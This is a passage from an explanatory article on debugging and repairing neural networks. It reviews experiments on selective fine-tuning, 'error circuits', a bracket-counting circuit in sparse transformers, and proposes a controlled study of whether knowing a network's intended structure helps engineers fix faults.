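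The table gives accuracy on new versions of the problems. For comparison, the researchers also trained every part on the same pairs of words. In another comparison, they used full solutions to train with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model | Before | Selected parts | Share of parts selected | All parts | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
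| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 0.17% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 1.59% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 0.44% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 0.25% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

The gains are real, but selecting which parts to train contributed little to them. Training all parts worked slightly better on two models and slightly worse on the other two, and the largest loss on four measures of other abilities was 0.6 points with either method. Finding the decisive word mattered much more. Using the first word that differed between the two solutions instead reduced the gain from training selected parts from 7.4 to 4.1 points on Gemma-2-9B and from 11.4 to 2.9 on Gemma-2-2B.

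There is somewhat better evidence for selecting which parts to train from a newer method, *RESCUE*. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched two models with 8 billion weights for "error circuits", which they define as sets of units whose removal corrects failures without spoiling right answers. They started from wrong solutions that another language model had corrected, then refined the search using solutions the model itself generated with some units switched off. They then trained only the weights belonging to the selected units.

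Repairing a maths error circuit containing 1.40% of the units raised accuracy on a set of collected failures from 6.0% to 75.5%. On a standard set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 80% to 91%, three points more than with ordinary fine-tuning. The repaired models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance on eight other benchmarks. Choosing where to train may therefore have some benefit, even if nobody knows what the chosen units compute. But an error circuit is defined only as a set of units whose removal helps. The definition doesn't specify what the units should have computed, so the engineer has no intermediate value to test after the repair.

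### A fault predicted from a circuit

The bracket-counting circuit in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers shows what a good description of a network's parts can add to debugging. The model predicts whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. One channel responds to each opening bracket, and an attention head averages this response over all the text so far. Another head makes two closing brackets more likely if the average is above a threshold.

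This method's weakness is that the average depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the model treats it as flat.

Gao and colleagues correctly predicted this failure from the circuit. On long nested lists, the model wrongly predicted a single bracket as the average fell. The researchers also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. The long-list failure occurred in the unpruned model too, which matters because Drori's tests showed that pruned circuits can misrepresent the full model. It also occurred in dense models of similar ability, although nobody had traced a bracket circuit in those.

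The researchers predicted a fault but did not repair it. A repair would have had a clear target, since the depth value should depend on how many brackets are still open, not on the length of the text. An engineer could penalize the difference between this value and the true depth on long lists. This might not work, because a head that takes averages would need some way to correct for length.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary (dense) one, with small translators that convert the activity of one into that of the other. They changed a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. If this approach holds up on harder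 tasks, engineers might get some of the benefits of known structure without replacing the original model.

### How the two kinds of debugging compare

The same five steps apply to an ordinary network, but the engineer has to find substitutes for the missing knowledge.

| Step | With known structure | In an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| State the expected values | Take them from the program, labels or causal model | Work them out from the task if possible, or infer them from successful runs |
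| Find the first wrong value | Compare each reading with its expected value | Rank parts by their effect on the failure, or compare right and wrong runs |
| Test the path | Insert the correct value | Copy activity from a successful run, or switch the part off |
| Retrain | Penalise the error in the part itself | Train all or selected parts on better answers |
| Check the repair | Test the answers and the intermediate value | Test the answers and other abilities |

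Known structure helps most in the first two steps. An engineer who knows that the carry should be 1 can find a broken carry unit from a single failing sum, whereas ranking parts by effect may put a working part first. Known structure helps less consistently in retraining. It helps a lot when the task loss gives a part no useful gradient, as with the adder's carry unit, or leaves training stuck, as with the multiplying transformer. When ordinary training already improves the answer, as in Prakash and colleagues' experiments, choosing the right parts may make little difference to accuracy.

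There is also no sharp boundary between the two kinds of network. Nobody had assigned roles to the multiplying transformer's heads, but knowing one important intermediate value, the running sum, was enough to repair the network.

### Where known structure falls short

For many tasks, nobody can specify the intermediate values, such as the scores a router gives its experts. People may also be unable to express what they know in the form a repair method needs. Enouen and Galhotra's students, for example, could mark a concept only as relevant or irrelevant to the whole task, so they couldn't say that it was good evidence for one kind of bird but misleading for another.

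A fault may also have no single location. Sun, Sun and colleagues note that a wrong decision can result from all of a network's neurons acting together. Even in sparse models, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They also found that the exact size of some values mattered, as well as whether they were on or off. Correcting one named part at a time could leave most of such a fault in place.

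Information can also bypass the named parts, as it did in the bird classifiers whose answers depended on more than their concept scores. Like the manual circuit for names, a description that omits such a route or a backup path can be accurate about every part it includes and still fail to explain an error.

Sparse models also need so much computing power that Gao and colleagues don't expect their method to produce models that compete with the most capable ones. Instead, they suggest studying one narrow but important behaviour of a large model by training a sparse model to match it on that behaviour alone. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve.

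### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared how well engineers repair the same fault with and without known structure. The closest user studies didn't make this comparison. Enouen and Galhotra's six students all worked with models whose concepts they could inspect, and Spinner and colleagues had four people try a visual debugging tool and comment on its usefulness. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), which draws on interviews with engineers, calls for tools that help them understand and repair defects as well as detect them, but it doesn't test whether known structure helps them do so.

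A fair test could give every engineer the same faulty network. Half would get a description of what its parts should compute, and the others would get only the wiring. Both groups would have the same training data and the same time. The researchers would then count how many engineers found the planted fault, how many previously unseen failures each repair fixed and how many right answers it broke. This would measure the value of the knowledge separately from the effort of building a network to fit it. Another group should also get a description with one mistake in it, because the neural module networks and the bird classifiers suggest that engineers will often have to work with flawed descriptions.
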